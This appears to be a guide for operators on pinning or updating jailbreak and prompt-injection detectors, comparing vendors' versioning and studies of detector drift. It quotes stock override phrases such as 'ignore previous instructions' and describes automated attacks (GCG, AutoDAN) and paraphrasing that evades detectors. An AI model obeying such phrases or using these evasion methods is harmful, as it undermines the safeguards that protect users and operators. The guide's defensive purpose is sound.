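# When to pin and when to update a jailbreak or prompt-injection detector

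## What jailbreak detectors are and what a version fixes

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be an attack before the text reaches a large language model. The text may be a user's prompt or a document that an application is about to pass to the model. The detector is separate from the model it protects and usually far smaller. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants or document tools either download a detector and host it themselves or call one as a cloud service. Either way, the supplier releases new versions from time to time, and the company has to choose between keeping its current version and updating. A newer version may detect attacks that the old one misses, but it may also block legitimate requests that the old one allowed.

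### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message, and any web pages or files the application fetches as one stream of text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many attacks to this lack of a boundary between data and instructions, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

In NIST's terms, a jailbreak is an attack by the model's own user to get around restrictions on its output. For example, a user might ask a chatbot trained not to swear to play a pirate who swears in every line. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of someone telling a translation app to ignore its directions and answer "Haha pwned!!". An indirect prompt injection comes from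 a third party, who plants the instruction in material that the application will process later, and the user, who has done nothing wrong, is often the victim. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising bot that receives the Declaration of Independence with an added line telling it to output "Injected.", and outputs that word instead of a summary.

The categories overlap, and suppliers define them differently. Jacob and colleagues say that a jailbreak defeats the model's safety training, while an injection defeats the application's prompt and need not ask for anything harmful. But Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* gives the label "Jailbreak" to a sample prompt that asks the model to ignore previous instructions and show its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). That prompt fits NIST's category of direct injection at least as well. The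 labels matter to an operator because they determine what counts as a mistake. Jacob and colleagues treat any query without an injection as benign, even a toxic one, so a detector that fits their definition perfectly would let through prompts that a jailbreak detector should flag.

### From request to decision

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, describes the simplest arrangement, in which every untrusted input goes through the detector first. The detector handles one string at a time, with no memory of earlier requests and no access to the model's reply. The application forwards inputs the detector classifies as benign and blocks the rest.

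Before classification, a tokenizer cuts the text into the short units that the classifier works on. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a modified tokenizer meant to resist attackers who break up words or insert spaces. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists a window of 512 tokens for the detector, less than a page of prose, and recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Splitting can make false blocks more likely. Suppose each harmless segment has a 1% chance of a false flag, these chances are independent, and one flagged segment is enough to block the document. A harmless ten-segment document then has a 9.6% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99^10).

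For indirect injections, it also matters which text the detector is given. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors' scores, says the planted instruction must be scored inside its host document, because that is how it arrives in practice. According to the study, a score for the instruction alone measures something else.

The prepared text then goes to the classifier. The survey *SoK* (2025) divides the techniques into hand-written rules, trained models, and large language models used as classifiers. Prompt Guard is a trained model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its first version as a fine-tuned copy of a small language model with 86 million parameters. Such a classifier returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. In Meta's documentation, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a crude attack scores 1.000.

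A detector flags text that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

The application can block a flagged request and return a refusal, let it through and log the flag, or queue it for a person to review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a variation on blocking. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, a user whose request to the model Claude Fable 5 is blocked gets a notice, and the request goes to another model, Opus 4.8. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each of its own conversations and attach a priority score for human reviewers. The main model does this instead of a separate detector, but the output serves the same purpose. At a setting that wrongly flags 1%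 of harmless conversations, this method flags 78% of those that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful.

The effect of an error depends on what happens to flagged requests. A false alarm in a review queue takes some of a reviewer's time, but at a blocking gateway, as Shire and Kim point out, it keeps a legitimate request from reaching the model.

### Why the detector can change faster than the model

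*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for keeping the detector separate from the model. Retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, so a deployed model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. An operator can retrain and replace a small classifier at any time without changing the model behind it. Jacob and colleagues also point out that installing a detector requires no change to the existing model.

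Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly safeguards can change. After Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The model returned to service with that classifier on 1 July 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By 7 August, Anthropic had loosened the model's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives wider access for legitimate research as the reason, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, put the cut in biology blocks at about 85%. The biology classifier screens for a subject rather than for jailbreaks as such, but changing it had the same effect on anyone building on Fable 5, because some requests that had failed in July succeeded in August under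 the same model name.

### What a version covers

A version most obviously fixes the classifier's weights, the numbers learned in training. New weights can change what a score means even when nothing else changes. Shire and Kim trained one detector design five times on the same data, varying only the random seed, and picked the threshold that worked best for each copy on a validation set. The five copies were almost indistinguishable on ordinary test data, but their best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. Part of that spread is probably harmless, since a detector whose scores bunch near 0 and 1 performs about equally well at many thresholds. The spread is still a good reason to test an old threshold before using it with new weights.

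A version may also fix the text preparation, the default threshold and any rules that run beside the classifier, such as lists of suspicious phrases. It also fixes the labels the classifier can return. Meta's first Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, while version 2 has only "benign" and "malicious". Meta calls version 2 a drop-in replacement, which is true for an application that blocks everything flagged. An application that handled the two labels differently, say by blocking jailbreaks but only logging injections, would need new code.

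Not every supplier covers all of these with one version number. In Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, an operator sets one filter version for a whole template (a stored configuration), but Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* says that the setting does not affect the filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses. With a downloaded model, the operator often sets the threshold in its own code, so the supplier's version does not fix it. Meta released Prompt Guard 86M in 2024 and last modified its public repository in November 2025, so the name alone does not identify the exact files that an application loaded. The repository's commit hash, a long string that changes whenever any file changes, identifies them.

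Pinning a detector means specifying one fixed version, so that the application does not adopt new releases automatically. Floating means following an alias, a label that the supplier can reassign to a different version. On Model Armor, a template that specifies v3 is pinned, while one that specifies "Stable" or "Latest" floats and moves to a new version when Google reassigns the alias. The operator's configuration does not change when this happens. Pins are not permanent, because suppliers retire old versions.

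### Error rates when attacks are rare

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. Its miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to flag, and its detection rate is the share it catches, so a 2% miss rate means a 98% detection rate. A detector's operating point is its false-positive rate and detection rate at its threshold.

A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate mean little without each other, or without the test data behind them. Jacob and colleagues found that Prompt Guard detected 9.4% of the injections in their benchmark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues found that it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, and so detected 86.9%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two tests differ in threshold, kind of attack and legitimate traffic.

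Percentages also hide the effect of volume. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are legitimate. Its detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 98% of attacks, which is close to what Shire and Kim's best detector achieved on data like its training data. Each day it flags 980 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests. Its precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is therefore 980 / (980 + 9,990), or 8.9%.

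Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces false alarms to 999 a day. If the detector still found 98% of attacks, about half of all flags would be real attacks, but a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. At that false-positive rate, Jacob and colleagues' own detector found 65.3% of attacks, far more than the earlier detectors they tested. The table applies these figures to the invented service, with 65.3% rounded to 65%.

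| Operating point (illustration) | False alarms a day | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | Flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, 98% detection | 9,990 | 980 | 20 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% false positives, 98% detection | 999 | 980 | 20 | 49.5% |
| 0.1% false positives, 65% detection | 999 | 650 | 350 | 39.4% |

Published calculations for the same mix of traffic are no better than the first row. Shire and Kim put the precision of their two neural detectors at 7.0% and 3.8% when there are 999 legitimate requests for every attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a precision of 0.4% for one detector when attacks make up 0.1% of cases. That detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but its precision is low because harmless cases so heavily outnumber attacks.

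Precision also depends on the kind of legitimate traffic. For the same detector at a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to resemble attacks. A service for security professionals or AI developers gets many harmless requests that resemble attacks. One of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors gave a score of 0.717 to a question about why a certain injection phrase would be risky in a legal research tool, so it would have blocked the person asking at the default threshold of 0.5.

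A supplier's operating point is also best treated as an estimate because researchers often choose the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the same data they report. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it favours the detectors, since a real deployment has to set its threshold before it sees the traffic. The false-positive rate on live traffic may be higher or lower. On the invented service, each tenth of a percentage point is 999 legitimate requests wrongly flagged a day.

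### What the decision weighs

An operator deciding whether to pin is weighing reproducibility, changed decisions on legitimate requests, and exposure to new attacks.

Reproducibility means that the same text gets the same decision next month as today. An operator needs it to explain a block to a customer, to rerun a test after changing another part of the application, or to work out what happened in an incident. Using a floating alias weakens reproducibility, because the alias may later point to a different version.

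A new version can also change individual decisions even when average accuracy stays the same. If the invented service moves to a version that also has a 1% false-positive rate, it will still block 9,990 legitimate requests a day, but not necessarily the same ones. A customer's routine prompt that worked for a year may now be blocked. The share of requests that two versions classify differently is called churn, and it can't be measured by comparing their average accuracy.

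Pinning a detector leaves the service more exposed over time, because attackers keep producing new jailbreaks and a fixed detector has learned only from those that existed when it was trained. In Piet and colleagues' data, the miss rate of one such detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. On the invented service, that would be a rise from 2 missed attacks a day to 55. The operator would have trouble noticing the change, because a wrongly blocked customer can complain but a missed attack raises no flag. A detector that is falling behind can log as few flags as one that is receiving fewer attacks.

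## Finding out what a provider lets you pin

Pinning gives stable decisions only if the provider leaves everything behind the version number alone. Some providers number the classifier itself. Others number only the customer's settings and may replace the classifier underneath, and some offer no numbers at all. An operator therefore has to find out what a provider means by "version", and six questions get most of the answer:

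1. Does a fixed version freeze the classifier, or only the operator's settings?
2. Can the provider change a version after its release without changing the number?
3. How long does a version last, and how much notice comes before it ends?
4. When a version ends, do requests fail, or does the provider screen them with another version?
5. Is there a changelog, and does it cover small revisions as well as new numbers?
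6. Does each response name the version that produced it?

### Google Model Armor

Google publishes detailed rules and dates for Model Armor, so each question has at least a partial answer. Operators could not choose a filter version until 25 May 2026. Before that, Google upgraded the jailbreak and prompt-injection filter in place. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record five such upgrades between March 2025 and March 2026, some of them in only one or two regions.

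One setting covers the whole template, so an operator can't keep an old jailbreak filter and take a new hate-speech filter in the same template. A template that names no version follows Stable, even if the operator created it before versions existed, so many customers get updates automatically without having chosen to.

A new version starts as Latest, which Google Cloud recommends for testing and for workloads that need recent models more than consistent behaviour. Google usually promotes it to Stable after rigorous testing, steady daily use and few customer problems, but may also do so to respond to a critical threat. The previous Stable version then becomes Legacy. Existing templates can keep using it for 90 days, though nobody can create a new template with it. It then becomes Retired.

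A template that still names a Retired version keeps working, because Google screens its traffic with the current Stable version instead. This avoids a gap in protection, but it also means that the detector changes on a date Google chose, despite the pin. Google's sample response for a Legacy version includes a warning with the retirement date and a message telling the operator to migrate. The documentation is inconsistent about when these warnings begin. According to one passage, every response includes lifecycle notices; according to another, a deprecation warning appears 30 days before retirement. In either case, an application that reads only the match result will miss them.

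These are the dates for most regions as of early December 2026:

| Model Armor version | Released | Current stage | Retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 30 January 2025 | Legacy | 17 December 2026 |
| v2 | 19 June 2025 | Legacy | 17 December 2026 |
| v3 | 25 May 2026 | Stable since 18 September 2026 | No date yet |
| v4 | 18 September 2026 | Latest | No date yet |

Version 3 spent 116 days as Latest before its promotion. If v4 took equally long, it would become Stable on 12 January 2027, and v3 would retire 90 days later, on 12 April. An operator could then have stayed pinned to v3 for 322 days from its release, or 206 days from its promotion. Google has not announced these dates, and they are extrapolated from a single interval, but they suggest that a pin on Model Armor lasts for months and that an operator who pins will need to plan for perhaps one forced version change a year.

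A provider can also change its published schedule. On 3 August, Google announced that v3 would become Stable on 31 August and that v1 and v2 would retire on 29 November. On 2 September, after the first date had passed, it changed the promotion date to "on or before September 25". It promoted v3 on 18 September and moved the retirement date to 17 December. The delay gave customers more time, but an operator floating on Stable could not have known in advance exactly which day its version would change.

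The version behind the Stable alias also depends on the region. In Seoul, Stable is still v1, so a company that uses the alias in both Seoul and Tokyo is running two different detectors. In Melbourne, v3 became Stable on 25 September, a week later than elsewhere, but v1 retires on 17 December, as it does elsewhere. That leaves 83 days between the two dates, a week less than under the general rule.

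### Changes to v3 and v4 after their release

Google recommends that customers specify a version number if they need "fixed, unchanged behavior even when aliases are updated". But Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists several changes under v3 and v4 dated after each version's release, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Some of the v3 entries may not reflect any change in the filters' decisions. Those for 16 and 22 June 2026 mainly record that the jailbreak filter became available in more regions. The 22 June entry also mentions better accuracy and fewer false positives, which could describe a new revision or repeat how v3 differs from its predecessors. The 20 July entry records that Google upgraded the filter for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, so some decisions under v3 probably changed, although not those of the jailbreak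 filter.

Google updated v4 on 12 November, 55 days after its release, without changing the version number. It raised the detection rate for jailbreaks, indirect injections and tool calls (the requests an AI agent makes to other software). It also raised the detection rate for conversational inputs and lowered their false-positive rate. In October, the history had only one entry for v4, in which Google Cloud described "minor updates" to address reported false positives. An operator who read that entry, tested v4 and pinned it would have received a substantially revised detector a few weeks later.

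Google might revise a version while it is Latest and freeze it on promotion to Stable, which would explain all of these entries. v3 was still Latest in June and July, and v4 was still Latest in November. But Google does not state such a rule, and its instructions for "filter immutability" give v4 as an example of a version number to pin.

A release note of 9 October also counts against that explanation. Google announced better jailbreak and injection detection for Workspace data, such as emails and documents, on its US and EU multi-region endpoints. The improvement applies to templates set to "v3 or later", and v3 had by then been Stable for three weeks. If Google built the improvement as a separate component, the v3 classifier itself could be unchanged. But that matters little to an operator that screens emails if the same email now gets a different decision. It is unclear from the note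 whether existing v3 templates received the improvement automatically.

Changes to input limits can also change decisions. In July 2025, Model Armor's jailbreak filter accepted up to 10,000 tokens, and it marked a longer document as skipped if it found nothing malicious. On 25 August 2026, Google announced that Model Armor could screen up to 65,536 tokens, but did not tie the new limit to any filter version. With the higher limit, the filter can give a full decision on some documents that it would previously have marked as skipped.

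Google's sample response includes the detector's version number, alias and release date, but no separate field for a revision within a version. Unless Google updates the release date when it revises a version, responses from 11 and 13 November would both identify the detector as the same v4. An operator that needs the detector to stay unchanged should ask Google in writing whether a version becomes immutable, at what stage, and whether the Workspace improvement is part of that version. Without an answer, pinning a version that is still at the Latest stage gives only weak assurance that the detector will stay the same.

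### Other hosted services

Oracle introduced version selection one day after Google. *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) announced it on 26 May for Oracle's guardrails, which screen for prompt injections, harmful content and personal data. Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*, in a copy hosted by another company, defines a version unusually broadly, as the protections together with the models, prompts and thresholds behind them. This covers nearly everything an operator would want to freeze. The detector returns only 0 or 1 for prompt injection, so the operator has no threshold of its own to readjust.

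Oracle's version numbers have three parts. The first changes when existing protections behave differently, and the second changes when Oracle adds features that leave existing behaviour alone unless the customer enables them. The third marks a patch, which Oracle defines as a low-risk improvement that doesn't change what a protection means. But patch 1.0.1 was meant to improve accuracy on prompt injection and harmful content, and a more accurate detector has to decide some requests differently. Pinning requires all three parts, because an operator who writes "1.0" gets the newest patch automatically, and so would have moved from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 without editing anything.

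Leaving the version out is even riskier, because Oracle says in one passage that the "default" version will run and in another that the latest available one will, and these may not be the same. The response does show which version ran, since Oracle's *GuardrailVersionResponse* has a required field for it.

Oracle promises no minimum lifetime. A version can be active, deprecated or retired, and Oracle's *GuardrailVersion* adds a preview state. An API call returns the state and any scheduled dates. Once a version retires, the customer must upgrade "to continue using the service", which suggests that requests naming the old version will fail. Google's fallback risks unexpected decisions, while a failed call to Oracle's detector could stop the application or, if the application forwards requests when screening fails, leave the model unprotected. An operator should find out before the retirement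 date which of these its code would do.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the equivalent service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses "version" in a narrower sense. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot that customers take of their working draft once they are satisfied with the settings, and its *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a numbered snapshot of a configuration. Neither page commits AWS to keeping the same classifier behind the snapshot.

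AWS's numbered guardrail snapshots probably do not pin the underlying detection. On 19 November 2025, AWS upgraded the content filters, prompt-attack detection and denied topics in its Standard tier for code-related text. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* says the upgrade took effect "without requiring changes to existing configurations". A numbered snapshot is an existing configuration, so older snapshots probably began using the new detection that day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) explains that the content filters now examine comments, variable names and text strings inside code. A guardrail could therefore have started blocking text in a coding assistant that it previously allowed, even though its version number had not changed. AWS does not explicitly confirm that the upgrade applied to older snapshots, so an operator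 should ask.

The answer also affects how an operator interprets its own tests. Bedrock has a test window for comparing guardrail versions. If both versions run on AWS's current classifier, the comparison measures only the change in settings, and going back to an earlier snapshot would restore the settings but not the earlier classifier.

Bedrock does offer a coarser choice between two tiers. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents this as control over when to adopt new capabilities. The November upgrade applied to Standard, so customers on the older Classic tier appear to have avoided it. But Classic is less robust, supports only English, French and Spanish, and doesn't detect attempts to extract the system prompt. AWS calls Classic "established", which isn't a commitment never to change it.

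CrowdStrike, a security company, updates the detectors in its AIDR service for all customers at once. In one release note, Lapine describes fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words such as "ignore", and better detection of several kinds of disguised attack. The changes "apply automatically". The note is more specific than many changelogs, and an operator could use it to choose test prompts. But the test would come after the update, unless CrowdStrike offers a way to delay a release.

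Prompt Shields is the jailbreak and prompt-injection detector on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* says that "new defenses are regularly added as new attack types are uncovered". Azure's dated versions, such as 2024-09-01, are versions of the programming interface. They fix the format of requests and replies, but they are not evidence that the classifier stays the same. Microsoft announces in *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* when old versions will lose support. Microsoft does release model versions for Azure Language, a separate text-analysis service, and retires them under a published policy.

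In July 2025, Donoher (2025), an Azure customer, reported in *Updates to content filtering?* that a prompt containing an incident report had triggered Azure's self-harm filter about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings. Donoher asked on Microsoft's public forum for a timeline of filter changes and worried that another "stealth" change might bring the blocks back.

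The only reply came from Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator, who wrote that Microsoft publishes no changelog for these classifiers and can tune them without changing the API version. That fits Microsoft's statement about regular additions, but it is not an official account of what happened to this prompt. The case also concerns a self-harm filter, so it is only indirect evidence about Prompt Shields. An operator on Azure should ask Microsoft whether the classifier can be pinned and whether Microsoft announces changes.

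OpenAI's moderation service offers both a moving name and a dated one. It classifies harmful content such as harassment, violence and self-harm but has no category for jailbreaks, so it can't replace a jailbreak detector, though its naming scheme is a useful comparison. The guide to the endpoint uses the alias "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI plans to upgrade the endpoint's underlying model continuously and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model whose name includes its release date. A dated name is normally a pin, but OpenAI's warning covers the whole endpoint, so an operator should confirm that the dated model is exempt from the upgrades.

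### Detectors that the operator runs

An operator that runs the detector on its own machines has more control, because the software changes only when the operator downloads a new version. Lakera, a security company, supplies its detector as a container, a package that holds the classifier and the software around it. Lakera's *Container version* (2026), the note for release 2.0.443, lists updated prompt-injection models alongside a fix to personal-data detection and faster processing.

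In the changelog in Lakera's *Container version*, every numbered release from 2.0.184 to 2.0.493 has the tag "stable", so an operator who wants to pin one release should specify its number. The entry for 2.0.474 lists a retrained prompt-injection model with better coverage of new attack variants. The entry for 2.0.493 mentions only model improvements based on client feedback, so the operator has to find out whether the jailbreak detector changed.

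When everything is packaged together, an operator who pins the detector also pins the software around it. Release 2.0.474 also fixed three publicly catalogued security flaws in Lakera's gateway software. An operator who stayed on the previous container to keep its detector unchanged would have gone without those fixes, unless Lakera supplied them separately. Operators may want to ask any container supplier whether it will patch the surrounding software without changing the model.

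Runlayer, which sells scanners for AI agents, explains more clearly what stays the same between versions. It puts a date and time in the name of each bundle of models. When one bundle introduced a new scanner, Runlayer listed in its changelog the models that were identical to those in an earlier bundle and stated that no existing scanner's scores changed. The bundle of 27 October 2026 adds a model that classifies the topic of a session. Self-hosted customers receive it in November, when a new release of Runlayer's infrastructure module changes the default image tag. A customer who relies on the default could get a new bundle through what looks like routine maintenance.

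Open-weight detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard allow the strictest pin. An operator can download the files at one commit hash, store its own copy and load only that copy. The weights then stay the same even if the supplier edits or deletes the repository.

The operator also has to do the work that a hosted provider would do. It has to pin the tokenizer, the threshold and the software that runs the model, and attach a version name to each decision. With no retirement date to force a review, an old detector can stay in service for years by default.

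| Detector | What a fixed version covers | Can detection change underneath it? | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | The versioned filters in a template | Yes, at least while the version is Latest | Stable takes over after 90 days as Legacy |
| Oracle guardrails | Models, prompts and thresholds | Not by design, if the operator gives all three parts | The operator must upgrade |
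| Amazon Bedrock | The operator's settings | Probably, judging by November 2025 | Ask AWS |
| OpenAI moderation | A dated model | Ask OpenAI | Ask OpenAI |
| CrowdStrike AIDR | No fixed version in the release note | Yes, automatically | Does not apply |
| Azure Prompt Shields | The programming interface | Yes, Microsoft regularly adds defences | Old interfaces lose support |
| Lakera container | Models and surrounding software | Not until the operator installs another container | Ask Lakera |
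| Open weights | The exact files at one commit | No, if the operator loads its own copy | The operator decides |

### Checking for unannounced changes

An operator can also look for changes itself by sending the same set of prompts to the detector every day and comparing the decisions. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose a provider's revision changes the decision on 0.1% of requests at the invented service, or 1,000 requests a day. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no affected prompts 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). With 5,000 prompts, the chance of missing the revision falls to 0.7%.

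If the detector returns detailed scores, the operator can make the test more sensitive by recording them along with the decisions, since a revision may shift many scores without pushing them across the threshold. Adding prompts that score close to the threshold also helps, because small changes in score affect the decisions on those prompts first.

Some services give different answers to the same input even on the same day, as Donoher's prompt suggests. The operator should therefore run the whole set several times at the start and note how often decisions vary. A later difference is evidence of a new detector only if it is larger than that variation.

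## Estimating how many new attacks an old version misses

Re-running a fixed set of test prompts can show whether a detector has changed, but not whether it is missing more new attacks, because the set doesn't include them. An operator with a pinned version therefore needs a separate estimate of how the version's miss rate grows with age. Researchers have measured that growth directly on jailbreaks from 2023. The evidence for the injections and agents of 2026 is less complete, and an operator will get a better estimate from its own logs.

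### A detector frozen for nine months

Most attack collections carry no dates, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however a researcher splits it. Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime to fill that gap. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate prompts from February to December 2023. The legitimate prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot.

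About 900 of the jailbreaks are dated examples from sites such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers relabelled them largely by hand. The other 3,000 simulate how attacks spread and come from JailbreakChat, where users posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived snapshots and kept 76 jailbreaks that fit into one message and could carry any harmful request.

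They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws simulated novices, who tend to find whatever is popular, so a jailbreak's chance of selection was proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The rest simulated experienced users, who follow trends, so the chance depended on how fast its net votes were rising. A jailbreak joined the pool on the day its votes peaked, which the researchers treated as when it went viral. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

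Piet and colleagues fine-tuned the detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period it missed 4.2% of attacks, while a copy they retrained every week missed 0.3%. The retrained copy also missed 0.3% in the last month.

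The threshold affects how many more attacks a detector misses as it ages. In the last month, the same frozen detector missed 2.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.5% at 0.1%. An operator that tolerates ten times as many false alarms can therefore keep an old version longer before misses reach a given level. Model size may matter too. At the 1% setting, a frozen detector about a third as large caught 93.5% of attacks on average, compared with 98.0% for the larger one. Piet and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust to drift, although the lower average could also mean that the small model was weaker from the start. Many commercial and open-weight detectors are smaller than either.

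These figures are better evidence that detectors decay than of how fast they decay. The dataset has roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 21 prompts. Most of the jailbreaks come from the 76 JailbreakChat templates, so missing one popular template could account for many of the 21. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the uncertainty on the 95.8% figure was 2 percentage points either way. The dates are also approximate. People could have been using a jailbreak for some time before it went viral, in which case it would have reached a real detector earlier than it reached the simulated one.

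### Gradual drift and new kinds of attack

JailbreaksOverTime mostly contains gradual drift. A template becomes popular, people copy it with small changes, and a newer one slowly replaces it. Piet and colleagues recorded the lowest score the frozen detector gave to any jailbreak each day, and found that it fell gradually over months. Each week's attacks were similar enough to the previous week's that a detector could keep up by retraining on its own labels. Falling scores on confirmed attacks give an operator early warning, because the detector's decision doesn't change until a score falls to the threshold.

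A completely new kind of attack may give no such warning. Piet and colleagues tested this with GCG and AutoDAN, two families of attack in which software searches for text that makes a model comply. Neither family appears in JailbreaksOverTime. They generated 24 reusable attacks with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, and combined each with 50 harmful requests. About three-quarters of the resulting prompts drew a harmful reply from the test model. The regularly retrained detector caught 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

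That detector was retrained every week, so having the latest version doesn't protect a service against an attack that the supplier hasn't seen. A small share of a new kind of attack can also cause more misses than months of drift. Suppose a new kind makes up 5% of the invented service's 1,000 daily attacks, and the detector catches 14% of it. The service misses 43 of those 50 attacks. Gradual drift that raised the miss rate to 4.2% across all 1,000 attacks would cause 42 misses.

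An old attack can also be new to a detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a detector that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Over about two months, Sangfor identified 15 threat scenarios that it needed to add, or roughly one every four days. One was role-play framing, one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. The count depends partly on how hard Sangfor was looking, and not all 15 would be relevant to a jailbreak detector. Of the six that the researchers describe in detail, three are jailbreak techniques and three are harmful subjects, such as help with gambling.

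The March version failed in different ways across these scenarios. It caught only 43% of the harmful gambling prompts. It caught 97% of the role-play attacks, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. An operator who tracked only the miss rate would have concluded that the old version handled role-play well. Sangfor chose these scenarios because they had caused trouble, so the percentages can't be used as the miss rate across all attacks.

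Scores on public benchmarks changed little between versions. On Aegis, a general safety benchmark, the March version scored 86.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and the last version in the study scored 88.5. But on Sangfor's test of misinformation about territorial disputes, the same two versions scored 21.6 and 99.1. Aegis has a fixed set of prompts, so a pinned detector will get about the same score on it every month, even if attacks change.

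### How far the 2023 figures carry to injections and agents

Piet and colleagues limited their dataset to reusable, handwritten jailbreaks that fit in one message. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't try to evade it. Each of these choices probably makes the measured decay slower than some operators will face.

The dataset leaves out automated attacks because they were rarer, expensive and required expertise. Google wrote in April 2026 that attackers had begun automating their operations with AI agents, which lowers the cost. Attackers can also probe a detector and adjust their attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas used an automated paraphraser with no access to the detectors' internals, and its rewritten injections raised the miss rate to nearly 100%. Even a new detector can reach that miss rate if someone has a reason to target it.

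There is some evidence that ordinary users' jailbreaks change slowly. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found that complexity features such as vocabulary, readability and length were roughly stable over time in WildChat. But they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever both the user's text and the reply were toxic, which includes many exchanges with no jailbreak technique. Wording can also change while complexity stays stable, and a text classifier can miss an attack when only the wording changes.

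For indirect injections, the closest thing to a longitudinal study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari and colleagues (2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The researchers then looked up older copies of the affected pages from the main crawl in the Internet Archive:

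| Time before October 2025 | Affected pages with an archived copy | Archived copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

A detector frozen in October 2024 would thus have scanned many pages a year later that already carried an injection when the detector was built. This suggests slow turnover, but the evidence is limited. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they undercounted new kinds of injection. The pages in the main crawl belong to only 285 hosts, and a single site that leaves one line of text in place can account for hundreds of pages. Looking backwards from October 2025 also misses injections that had disappeared by then. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find 34% of the injections that had been in the pages' HTML elements,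 though some sites may have shown different content to automated browsers.

Google repeated a similar scan on several crawls and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were unsophisticated, and Google didn't see significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Even if the kinds of attacks stay the same, a detector will miss more of them as volume grows. If the invented service received 32% more attacks and its miss rate stayed at 4.2%, it would miss 55 a day instead of 42.

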